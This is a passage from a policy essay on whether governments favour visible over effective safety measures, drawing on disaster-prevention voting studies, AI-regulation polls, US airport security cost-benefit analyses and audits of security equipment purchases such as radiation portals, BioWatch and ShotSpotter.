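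People might say they favor prevention because it sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues tested whether they would still support it when it required tradeoffs. They asked respondents to rate four versions of a governor running for reelection, which differed in whether the governor had raised spending on prevention or relief. When spending had risen, they told respondents that the governor had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it". Raising prevention spending increased support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

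In Gailmard and Patty's model, the risk of corruption makes voters suspicious of prevention. These respondents rated that risk between a fair and a good reason to favor relief, and found several other reasons more persuasive. Overall, arguments for relief reduced support for putting prevention first from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and arguments for prevention reduced support for putting relief first from 0.61 to 0.55.

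Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes on 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all measures referred this way from 1990 to 2016. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly below that average, so the safer conclusion is that prevention does about as well as other causes on the ballot, not better. In the one case with a statewide poll, a California flood measure in 2006, 59.6 percent of likely voters said they would support it and 64.3 percent of voters did.

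In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide a hypothetical $100 million budget between "preparing for disasters" and "providing disaster relief." The median respondent who received no further information gave 48 percent to prevention. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is below half, while Gilens and colleagues read it as a sign of strong support because the actual share is so much lower. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, prevention received about 6 percent of federal disaster spending.

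Respondents who had read nothing about policy gave prevention an average of $44.4 million. Those who first read that more prevention could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it $5.25 million more on average. A description of what relief can do had no significant effect. Voters can evidently learn that prevention is good value, but respondents shifted only about a twentieth of the budget in response to a claimed fourteenfold saving.

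In an experiment that bears more closely on effectiveness, Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would reduce future flood damage by about $20 million and varied its price at random. The dam would save about $1.43 for each dollar spent if it cost $14 million, and $10 if it cost $2 million. Yet average support was 62.9 on a scale up to 100 at $14 million, and only 4.8 points higher at $2 million. People who respond this weakly to price would give a politician little reward for choosing a much better prevention project over a mediocre one.

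### How popular prevention can fail to win votes

The election results and the surveys can both be right, because they measure different things. Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted based on whatever they happened to have heard. Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what the governor had done, and they limit their conclusion to cases where prevention and relief are "equally observable and salient". A ballot measure similarly tells voters about the project. In an ordinary election, many voters may not have heard about the prevention work.

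News can raise interest in prevention for a while. In late 2006, about a year after Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, according to Healy and Malhotra. The questions in the two surveys differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

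Lack of information could explain why prevention won no votes in the American data, but this explanation still needs a direct test, which would require data on what people in each county had heard about prevention before they voted. Marx's finding on media use comes closest, but it covers other countries and other kinds of spending.

Legislators may make the problem worse. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in prevention and relief, but legislators reported that they would respond less to attentive voters' wishes on prevention. The 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, attributes the spending imbalance partly to legislators' belief that the public cares more about relief.

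A mistaken belief that voters don't value prevention could sustain itself. A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicize it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward her for it at the next election, which seems to confirm her belief.

Nicholas Short, who worked with Gilens on the surveys, has told officials that they are wrong to expect punishment for spending on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. Nothing in the surveys suggests that voters will reward a program they haven't heard about, and an agency that must keep its methods secret can give only a limited explanation.

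Publicity might not be enough. Gilens and colleagues note that disaster victims have strong reasons to press for relief, while prevention gives a small benefit to many people, who may never know they received it. Officials may listen to whoever presses hardest, even when they know what the majority prefers.

### Surveys on AI safety

Surveys on AI regulation mostly ask whether people want it and how strict it should be. In the most informative recent one, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation". The average answer was well above the midpoint of the seven-point scale in every country.

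They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. The proposals varied in their aim (safety or innovation), who would regulate (governments or technology firms), and whether regulation would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for the other two features. The preference was weaker among highly educated people, people with high incomes, and those in professional or managerial jobs, and it was not statistically significant in China.

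The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" did not refer specifically to misuse of the most advanced models or to misalignment. No feature described whether outsiders could check a measure or how much harm it would prevent.

Several American polls from 2026 asked about more specific measures:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, offered a choice between mandatory testing of AI models, voluntary testing and release without testing. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), the results were 71, 17 and 12 percent.
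- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, in which 86 percent wanted "a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems". The institute also campaigns for AI regulation.
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18–19. One question asked how far they would support or oppose making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems.
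- In Massachusetts, 75 percent of voters supported a proposed AI regulation bill, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

In Britain, *2025 Poll Results* (2025) by ControlAI, also an advocacy group, reports a poll with YouGov in which 71 percent supported a licensing regime for AI and 74 percent supported giving the country's AI safety institute the powers of a regulator.

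Nearly all these measures are visible. Anyone can check whether a law requires tests, whether a company has published its results, or whether a regulator exists. Their popularity is not evidence that people prefer them to hidden measures, because the polls included no hidden measures. The off switch is a partial exception, since outsiders would struggle to confirm that it worked. But the word "guaranteed" removed that doubt for respondents, so their answers measured demand for a perfect device, which nobody can promise.

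Surveys of officials are fewer and less current. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Across both surveys, 72 percent thought regulation ensuring that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, and 52 percent favored audits for bias in hiring systems. The two questions concern different problems, so the gap does not show that officials care less about audits. Like the off-switch question, the broader question is also worded as though the regulation succeeds.

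Hatz and colleagues also asked the officials whether they "would feel adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI now. Thirty percent said yes and 52 percent said no. State legislators may be similarly unsure. In March 2026, an anonymous poll of 40 Ohio legislators found continuing confusion over how to regulate AI and who should do it, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Officials this unsure would find it hard to judge hidden safety work and might prefer something they can check, but neither survey asked them to choose between the two.

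None of these surveys made respondents choose between a visible safety measure and a more effective hidden one, so it remains untested whether voters or legislators favor AI measures because they are visible. The surveys also didn't have officials guess what their voters want, so it is unknown whether officials misread the public on AI as they do on disasters.

A researcher could run this test without much difficulty by adding two features to Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment: whether outsiders can check the measure, and how much harm experts expect it to prevent. Suppose public checking made people 10 points more likely to choose a proposal, and each 10 percent reduction in harm made them 5 points more likely. Respondents would then be willing to give up a 20 percent reduction in harm for a measure they could check. However, telling people how well a hidden measure works makes it less hidden,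 just as the disaster surveys told people about spending they might otherwise have missed. A separate group would need to see the same proposals without the experts' estimates, since voters usually don't have them.

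## Airport security after 2001: which measures reduced risk

Favoring measures that voters can see does little harm if those measures also work well. Airport security in the United States is a good test of whether they do, because auditors, academics and undercover testers have all examined it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the checkpoints and describes its defenses as 21 layers, ranging from intelligence work and bomb-sniffing dogs to locked cockpit doors and the passengers themselves.

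### Watching passengers for signs of deception

One layer of airport security was SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). Its officers watched travelers for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent those who showed enough of them for extra screening. If more signs appeared, or a document looked forged, they called the police. TSA deployed the program to 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. By 2012 it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and by late 2013 it had cost about $900 million, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

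TSA tried SPOT, its behavior detection program, at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 to learn whether airports could run it, not whether it caught dangerous people. GAO later examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies from 60 years. They showed that people who rely on behavioral signs detect deception about as well as chance, or slightly better. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective.

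The department's main evidence for SPOT was its own April 2011 study, in which SPOT picked out more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. GAO considered the result inconclusive. Officers knew which passengers they had selected at random, which may have affected how they treated them. TSA collected data at 24 airports from the start but added 18 others more than seven months later, so differences between seasons and airports could have distorted the comparison. The study also counted anyone with a fraudulent document as "high-risk", whether or not they were planning an attack.

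Even skilled officers would struggle with a task like this, because attackers are so rare. About 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Suppose that ten of them were planning an attack, and that officers flagged half of the attackers and only one in 1,000 of everyone else. They would flag five attackers and 1.3 million innocent people.

GAO recommended that TSA limit funding for the program until it had valid evidence. The department refused, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the behavioral signs. In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency reported its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36, and in 2017 it gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO found valid evidence in three of these sources, which supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the program in fiscal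 year 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint screening. TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for reducing the number of officers in the program.

The auditors examined whether SPOT worked but not why officials had chosen it. The program does not fit neatly into either category of measure, because the public knew it existed but TSA kept the list of signs secret, so outsiders could not tell whether officers were applying it properly.

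### Air marshals and cockpit doors

Two other layers are easier to compare because they protect against the same attack, a repeat of the September 11 hijackings. In 2008 the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated what each costs per life saved. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, put the cost of reinforced cockpit doors at $40 million a year. Air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, cost $900 million a year, including the revenue that airlines lose by giving them free seats. The formula is:

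cost per life saved = annual cost / (share of risk removed × deaths per year without the measure)

The estimate of deaths assumes that without new security, an attack like the one in 2001 would happen once every ten years. That attack killed about 3,000 people, so the average would be 300 deaths a year.

The share of risk each measure removes is also an assumption. Stewart and Mueller assumed that security before boarding removes half of the risk. They divided the other half equally among the doors, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, giving each 16.67 percent. But marshals can help only on the flights they board. Press estimates put them on less than 5 percent of flights, and Stewart and Mueller used 10 percent because marshals may choose riskier flights. This lowers the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

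| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $0.8 million | $180 million |

American regulators typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Hardened cockpit doors meet this standard, but air marshals cost far more per life saved than regulators would accept.

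Nobody measured the shares of risk, so Stewart and Mueller tried several alternatives to see how much the answer depends on them. The last row of the next table shows the result of their formula if attacks are ten times rarer.

| Assumption | Doors, cost per life saved | Marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $0.8 million | $180 million |
| Security before boarding removes 80% of the risk | $2 million | $450 million |
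| Security before boarding removes none of it | $0.4 million | $90 million |
| Crew and passengers do not resist | $0.53 million | $120 million |
| One attack per century | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

Air marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved as the doors in every row, because they cost 22.5 times as much and cover a tenth as many flights. The changes between rows don't affect either number. The ratio would be smaller if a marshal on board were much more useful than a locked door. But even if marshals stopped every hijacking on their flights and no other security measure worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

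The case for the doors depends more on how often attacks would happen. By the same formula, the doors cost less than $10 million per life saved only if an attack on the scale of 2001 would otherwise occur at least once every 125 years. Marshals would meet that standard only if there would otherwise be nearly two such attacks every year. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the true rate might be close to zero, since hijackers had killed nobody within the United States in the years before 2001.

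A later study, *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013), counted economic damage as well as deaths and reached a similar conclusion. Stewart and Mueller assumed a loss of $50 billion per attack and found that air marshals would be worth their cost only if more than two attacks a year would succeed without them. They proposed cutting the marshals' funding by three quarters, doubling a $22 million program that trains and arms volunteer pilots, and fitting every airliner with a light barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open. By their estimate, keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points more.

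### Visibility and value for money

A preference for visible measures can't explain overspending on air marshals. Marshals travel undercover, and their service does not disclose how many flights they are on, whereas any passenger can see a cockpit door.

The marshal service grew from 33 marshals before the attacks to several thousand, and politicians can point to that growth. If this is enough to make the service visible, then nearly every public program with a known budget is visible too, and visibility no longer explains why funders choose one over another.

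*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) estimated the value of a wider range of measures. It assumed a 15 percent chance each year of an attack that would succeed without security, and a loss of $25 billion from a successful attack. By its estimate, air marshals removed 0.07 percent of this risk, which is worth about $2.6 million a year. The paper assigned $105.5 million of the marshals' budget to stopping such bombs, which implies a benefit of about two cents per dollar spent.

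| Measure | Can passengers see it? | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| VIPR teams (mixed squads that patrol airports) | Yes | $0.69 |
| FBI-led task forces and police | Mostly not | $0.69 |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | Yes | $0.44 |
| No-fly list and passenger pre-screening | No | $0.31 |
| Checkpoints and document checks | Yes | $0.15 |
| Intelligence | No | $0.12 |
| Behavior detection officers | Partly | $0.05 |
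| Air marshals | No | $0.02 |

Sorting the measures by visibility, which Stewart and Mueller did not do, reveals no clear pattern. VIPR teams (the V stands for "visible") do as well as police work and much better than intelligence. None of these three returns a full dollar per dollar spent, but Stewart and Mueller accept any measure that returns more than 33 cents, because the costs and benefits are uncertain. Resistance by passengers and crew costs almost nothing and returns $140 per dollar.

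These figures are rough because Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each layer stops an attack. They chose phrases such as "probably not" and converted them into probabilities (25 percent in that case). They also had to guess how much of each budget goes toward stopping bombs. The attack rate they assumed is high, since nobody had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for decades. A lower rate would shrink every figure in the last column by the same proportion without changing the ranking.

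Officials did not consistently protect funding for visible measures either. In 2017, Representative Bill Keating said the government was cutting the VIPR teams from 31 to eight, according to ABC News. He suggested that TSA was losing money to President Trump's planned border wall, which would have been even more visible.

### What undercover testers found

Checkpoints are the most visible and most expensive layer of airport security, at $3.5 billion a year. Passengers see officers search bags but not how often the officers miss a weapon. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, checks this by sending testers who pose as passengers and try to carry mock bombs and weapons through.

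In 2015 screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, according to officials who had heard the results (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Other officials confirmed the results to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). Seventy tests is a small sample, but a reliable checkpoint would not fail 67 of them by chance. John Roth, the inspector general at the time, blamed the technology, the procedures and human error. He told Congress, "We found layers of security simply missing" (Roth, 2015). The results did not surprise TSA, because its own tests had shown similar failures (Defense Daily, *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*).

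Roth's office conducted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and 2016 (Roth 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). After another round in 2017, an ABC News source put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent (Fortune 2017). The inspector general's official summary gives no rate and lists only the weaknesses testers found in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures (DHS OIG 2017). Because the details are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the change from 95 to 80 percent came from better screening or easier tests. In 2019, GAO found that TSA had set no time frames or milestones for fixing the weaknesses found in covert tests.

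Most attacks can still fail even when checkpoints have a high failure rate. In Stewart and Mueller's 2018 model, all the layers of security together stop 93.1 percent of bombers who belong to a terrorist organization and are determined to try. They assumed that checkpoints stop 30 percent. If checkpoints stopped only 5 percent, close to the 2015 result, the bombers' chance of success would rise from 6.9 to 9.4 percent.

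Much of the protection in Stewart and Mueller's model has little to do with security spending. They assume that 35 percent of bombs would be defective and that half of the aircraft would survive an explosion. Without these two assumptions, the model's layers stop about 79 percent of attempts instead of 93 percent.

### Keeping shoes on

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. The government began requiring passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). On July 8, 2025, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the requirement.

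The official announcement, in Albuquerque International Sunport's *No More Bare Feet* (2025), promised shorter waits and a more pleasant experience. Noem said new technology and multiple layers of security would keep standards high. Ali (2025) reports in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* that the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport and was "fully confident" in it.

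Seven weeks later the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent Noem an urgent notice about the results of new covert tests. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, cites a Wall Street Journal report that some full-body scanners "can't scan shoes". According to that report, Cuffari's office concluded that the new policy had inadvertently created a vulnerability.

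The department classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Noem told Congress that the department had carried out all of Cuffari's recommendations, but Cuffari wrote in March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this. In April, Duckworth demanded that TSA withdraw its "shoes-on" policy, and the recommendations were still "open and unresolved", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. By September, TSA was considering easing more rules, according to Hirasuna's *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11* (2026).

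Stewart and Mueller had argued in 2018 that removing shoes makes almost no difference to the overall risk, and noted that many European countries do not require it. Cuffari's finding does not necessarily contradict them. A scanner may miss a bomb in a shoe, but the overall risk may still change little if few people attempt such an attack and other security measures stop some of those who do. However, Stewart and Mueller based their estimate on judgment, whereas Cuffari's office tested the equipment in use.

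Making passengers take off their shoes was a highly visible measure, and a politician dropped it to please them. Travelers notice faster queues but cannot see whether screeners miss more bombs. Visibility can therefore count against a safety measure when its costs are easier to see than its benefits.

### Layers and deterrence

Defenders of airport security argue that no single layer has to work well. In a 2013 study, Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of 11 layers before boarding had only a 10 percent chance of stopping a hijacker. A hijacker would then have a 31 percent chance (0.9¹¹) of getting past all 11, so together the layers would stop 69 percent of hijackers.

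This is a good reason not to abandon a layer just because it often fails, but it only weakly supports adding expensive new ones, since each new layer can stop only the attackers who get past all the others.

The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is not always true. In 2016 an airport employee in Somalia handed a passenger a bomb hidden in a laptop after the passenger had cleared the checkpoint. An accomplice like this defeats several layers at once. When Stewart and Mueller included one in their 2018 model, the share of attacks stopped fell from 93.1 to 88.3 percent. Passengers might also hesitate to tackle a hijacker if they think a marshal is on board.

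Covert tests also don't measure how many people never attempt an attack for fear of being caught. Stewart and Mueller estimate that including this deterrence would raise the protection against bombs to more than 98 percent. They found 124 cases of planned Islamist terrorism in the United States after September 11, and none targeted airliners there. This is consistent with security deterring attacks on planes. It also suggests that some terrorists chose other targets, in which case the country as a whole gained less than air travelers did.

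A measure can deter only people who know about or suspect it, which favors visible measures. For this reason, Stewart and Mueller think VIPR teams and dogs may be worth more than their table shows. But a hidden measure can also deter attackers if they know it might be there. With marshals on 10 percent of flights, a group that hijacked four planes would have a 34 percent chance of meeting marshals on at least one. Stewart and Mueller allowed for this in 2013 by raising the marshals' chance of foiling a hijacking from 10 to 25 percent. Under that assumption, marshals reduced the overall risk by 1.7 percentage points, which would still justify their cost only if there were about 1.4 otherwise successful attacks a year.

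Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a checkpoint that looks thorough may deter them even if it misses most weapons, as long as its failure rate stays secret. This gives officials a reason to withhold test results. But secrecy also makes it harder for the public to demand improvements, and in the dispute over shoe screening, it kept a finding from the agency that would have had to act on it.

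### The value of reassurance

In 2007, Schneier argued for reassuring people who are needlessly frightened, and his argument could also justify airport checkpoints. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* quotes another writer, who claimed that many people would not have flown without the checkpoints.

Visible security could have a large economic benefit if it calms travelers. Stewart and Mueller cite a study by the research organization RAND, which estimated that a missile attack that brought down an airliner would cause more than $15 billion in losses, assuming that the government closed US airspace for a week and air travel fell by 15 percent over the next six months. Preventing even a tenth of that loss would be worth $1.5 billion. But most of this benefit would come in the months after an attack, while a permanent program costs money every year.

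Schneier also warned that people who feel safer than they are make poor decisions, and he thought security theater usually costs more than it is worth. Even in his maternity ward example, he credited the fall in abductions mostly to hospitals' education programs, which few parents would have noticed.

Schneier supported his case with examples rather than experiments. The National Guard troops he defended might have calmed some travelers and alarmed others, who could have seen armed soldiers as a sign that another attack was likely. To measure the effect, researchers could post troops at some terminals on randomly chosen days, then ask passengers at terminals with and without troops how likely they think an attack is and whether they plan to fly again. Comparing the answers with the actual risk would show whether the troops had corrected people's fears or given them false confidence.

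## Buying security equipment: what procurement studies and auditors found

TSA employs most of the people who run its checkpoints, but governments buy much of their other protection from private companies. The seller has to deliver what the contract describes, but the buyer may also need many things that nobody managed to specify.

### Contracts and deadlines

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. In their model, the provider can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, and a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee to do both. But the contract leaves out some aspects of quality, because nobody can describe them precisely enough for a court to enforce. The contractor usually cuts costs too far because he ignores the damage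 to those aspects.

Suppose a contract for radiation detectors specifies their number, delivery date and response to a standard test source. A cheaper casing would save the supplier $10,000 per detector but cause breakdowns that cost the buyer $25,000. The supplier will use the cheaper casing, even though the two parties together lose $15,000. More generally, a supplier gains whenever it saves money by lowering quality that the contract doesn't specify, but the change is worth making only if it saves the supplier more than it costs the buyer.

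A buyer may know that her detectors keep breaking down but have difficulty proving a breach of contract to a judge, who is as much an outsider as any voter. Even officials who don't care about publicity therefore favor contract terms that outsiders can check. A government that hires a company to test AI models can specify how many tests it wants and when, but not how hard the testers should try to make a model fail.

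Hart and his colleagues applied the model mainly to prisons. They used it to decide who should provide a service, which is a separate question from whether buyers avoid work they cannot specify.

Deadlines can also lead to poor purchases. Many US agencies lose any money they have not spent by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal purchasing in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or about 9 percent of annual spending. Information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) estimated that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value. One agency that could carry unused technology money into the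 next year had neither the rush nor the drop in quality. This suggests that the deadline caused the problem, although a single agency is thin evidence.

These officials had no one to impress. Someone who saw only their purchases might still suspect them of buying for show, because an agency with a week to place an order can probably buy only things that a contract can describe quickly.

### Radiation portals at the border

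Trucks entering the United States pass between large radiation detectors called portal monitors. The older monitors cannot identify the source of the radiation, so granite and cat litter set them off. Officers must then inspect the truck again with other equipment. In 2005 the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, a new part of the Department of Homeland Security, began work on the advanced spectroscopic portal, which would detect radiation and identify its source in one pass.

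The department planned to install 80 of the new portals quickly and about 1,400 in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program*. The detection office put the cost of the whole program at $2 billion to $3 billion. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) estimates that each new portal would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for an old one.

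In 2006 the office defended the purchase with a cost-benefit analysis, but GAO found that the office had assumed the portals' performance instead of using test results. That October, Congress barred the department from buying the portals at full scale until the secretary certified that they would bring a "significant increase in operational effectiveness", a phrase Congress did not define. Congress renewed the condition each year, and from the second year it also required the secretary to consult the National Academy of Sciences.

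In 2007, testers calibrated the portals with the same radioactive sources and shielding they used in the tests, which could have inflated the results. GAO called the methods biased. The department disputed this and convened its own review team, which found no bias in the results but described parts of the testing as "not ideal".

In July 2008 the department wrote its own certification criteria, which required little improvement in detecting weapons material. GAO pointed out that the portals could meet them and still miss certain nuclear materials behind anything more than light shielding. The criteria were stricter about false alarms. Among trucks whose only radioactive cargo was naturally occurring material, the new portals had to send at least 80 percent fewer for a second inspection than the old ones did.

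GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) describes three rounds of field tests at border crossings and seaports. In early 2009, the new radiation portals sent more trucks for a second inspection than the old ones. With higher alarm thresholds that summer, the new portals sent about 70 percent fewer, but most of the remaining alarms falsely indicated material for a nuclear weapon. The new portals also shut down during the summer test without alerting the officer, who would have let unscreened cargo into the country if the old portals had not been running alongside them.

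The department then gave up on using the portals for first inspections. In late 2010 it tested them for second inspections only, and they failed six of ten criteria. The equipment sometimes would not switch on at the start of the day, and direct sunlight interfered with it.

The secretary canceled the program in October 2011. By then it had cost about $230 million (Government Executive, *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort*, 2011), roughly a tenth of the original plan. The office had already bought 36 portals, and universities and national laboratories later used some of them for research, according to Defense Daily's *After Cancellation, DNDO Has Found Uses for Next-Gen Rad Portals*.

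Even the decision to cancel rested partly on weak analysis. Officials argued that trucks could not hold the speed of 2 miles per hour that the portals needed for second inspections. They could not give GAO data to support this, and the office's acting director later told Congress that trucks could hold that speed at state weigh stations.

### Air samplers for biological attacks

In 2003, after the anthrax attacks of 2001 drew attention to the danger of biological weapons, the federal government began installing air samplers in American cities under a program called BioWatch. The samplers draw air through filters, which technicians collect and take to public health laboratories. Confirming a dangerous organism can take 12 to 36 hours, according to a 2012 GAO report. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that by that year the program had cost about $1 billion and produced more than 100 false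 alarms.

The department wanted to replace the samplers with a third generation that would test the air automatically, four to six times a day. It expected to spend $5.8 billion on the new system through fiscal year 2028. But the prototypes were not durable or sensitive enough in field and laboratory tests.

GAO advised the department to delay the purchase until it had reconsidered whether it needed the new system. The department agreed to reconsider but refused to delay, according to Nextgov's *DHS defends acquisition plan for bioweapon detectors* (2012). It then commissioned a comparison of the alternatives and concluded from it that automatic testing was not worth the cost of switching. The department canceled the third generation in April 2014 and kept the older samplers, according to HSToday.

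In 2014 GAO told Congress that, after more than a decade of use, information was still scarce about the older samplers' limits of detection, the smallest amounts of an organism that they reliably pick up. If the limit is high, the system may catch a large release and miss a small one, so without this number nobody can estimate which attacks BioWatch would catch or how much harm it prevents per dollar. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) advised the department not to pursue any upgrades until it had established what the existing system could do.

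### Microphones that listen for gunfire

ShotSpotter is a network of acoustic sensors that picks up sounds resembling gunshots and locates their source. An employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police. More than 170 American cities and towns have adopted the system, according to the National Institute of Justice. The company originally promised buyers more arrests and convictions for gun crimes, and so less gun violence, according to Northeastern University's *What Does the Science Say About ShotSpotter*.

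In 2018, Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. The city relied on a contract awarded by Louisville, Kentucky, instead of seeking its own bids. In December 2020, eight months before the contract expired, the city extended it for two years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of 50,176 alerts over 17 months, or 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome.

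An alert that leads to no evidence can still be correct, since a gunman may miss his target and leave before officers arrive. But the inspector general also cited a study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found the technology had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

New York City's contract was worth $54.6 million. From 2022 it set a performance target of 90 percent, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* criticizes. The formula is:

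score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise this score because each one adds to the number of alerts. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78 percent. If it had sent 165 more alerts, all for firecrackers, it would have scored 270/300, or 90 percent.

The comptroller's auditors found that 20 percent of alerts in July 2022 and 17 percent that September led to confirmed shootings. From January to June 2023 the share was 8 to 13 percent, although the company's score had risen above 90 percent in all five boroughs. The company may have become more willing to send alerts, but the time of year or a fall in shootings could also explain the drop.

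The system did alert the police to some shootings they might otherwise have missed. In June 2023, police confirmed 122 shootings after alerts, including 33 that nobody had reported to 911. The latest three years of service cost $22 million, which works out to about $18,500 for each of that month's 33 unreported shootings. That excludes the 427 hours officers spent that month on alerts without confirming a shooting. Officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner than they reached 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, while public data had suggested a five-minute advantage.

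Answering so many alerts may slow the police down elsewhere. Using Chicago dispatch records, Topper found that ShotSpotter delayed officers' arrival at the most urgent 911 calls by nearly two minutes, and that their chance of making an arrest on emergency calls fell by about 9 percent. After the city switched the system off, responses to urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in areas where sensors had been installed, roughly twice the improvement elsewhere, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After ShotSpotter*. The difference of about two minutes is close to Topper's estimate.

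SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this analysis ignores the seasons and has no published method. Comparing areas within one city partly answers the objection about seasons, though gun crime may vary more by season in some neighborhoods than in others.

The two cities responded differently. In February 2024, Chicago announced that it would not renew its ShotSpotter contract. Aldermen voted overwhelmingly for an ordinance that would have let them keep the system, but Mayor Brandon Johnson vetoed it (Police Magazine, *Mayor Ends Chicago's Use of ShotSpotter*, 2024). Nine companies had offered a replacement by spring 2025, but the city had still not chosen one in June 2026 (Gallardo, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*, 2026).

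New York's comptroller advised the police not to renew the ShotSpotter contract without a fuller evaluation, and the police replied that ending the service might endanger the public. The comptroller's office sent the renewal back in February 2025, but only because of procedural flaws (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

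### Why the agencies bought these systems

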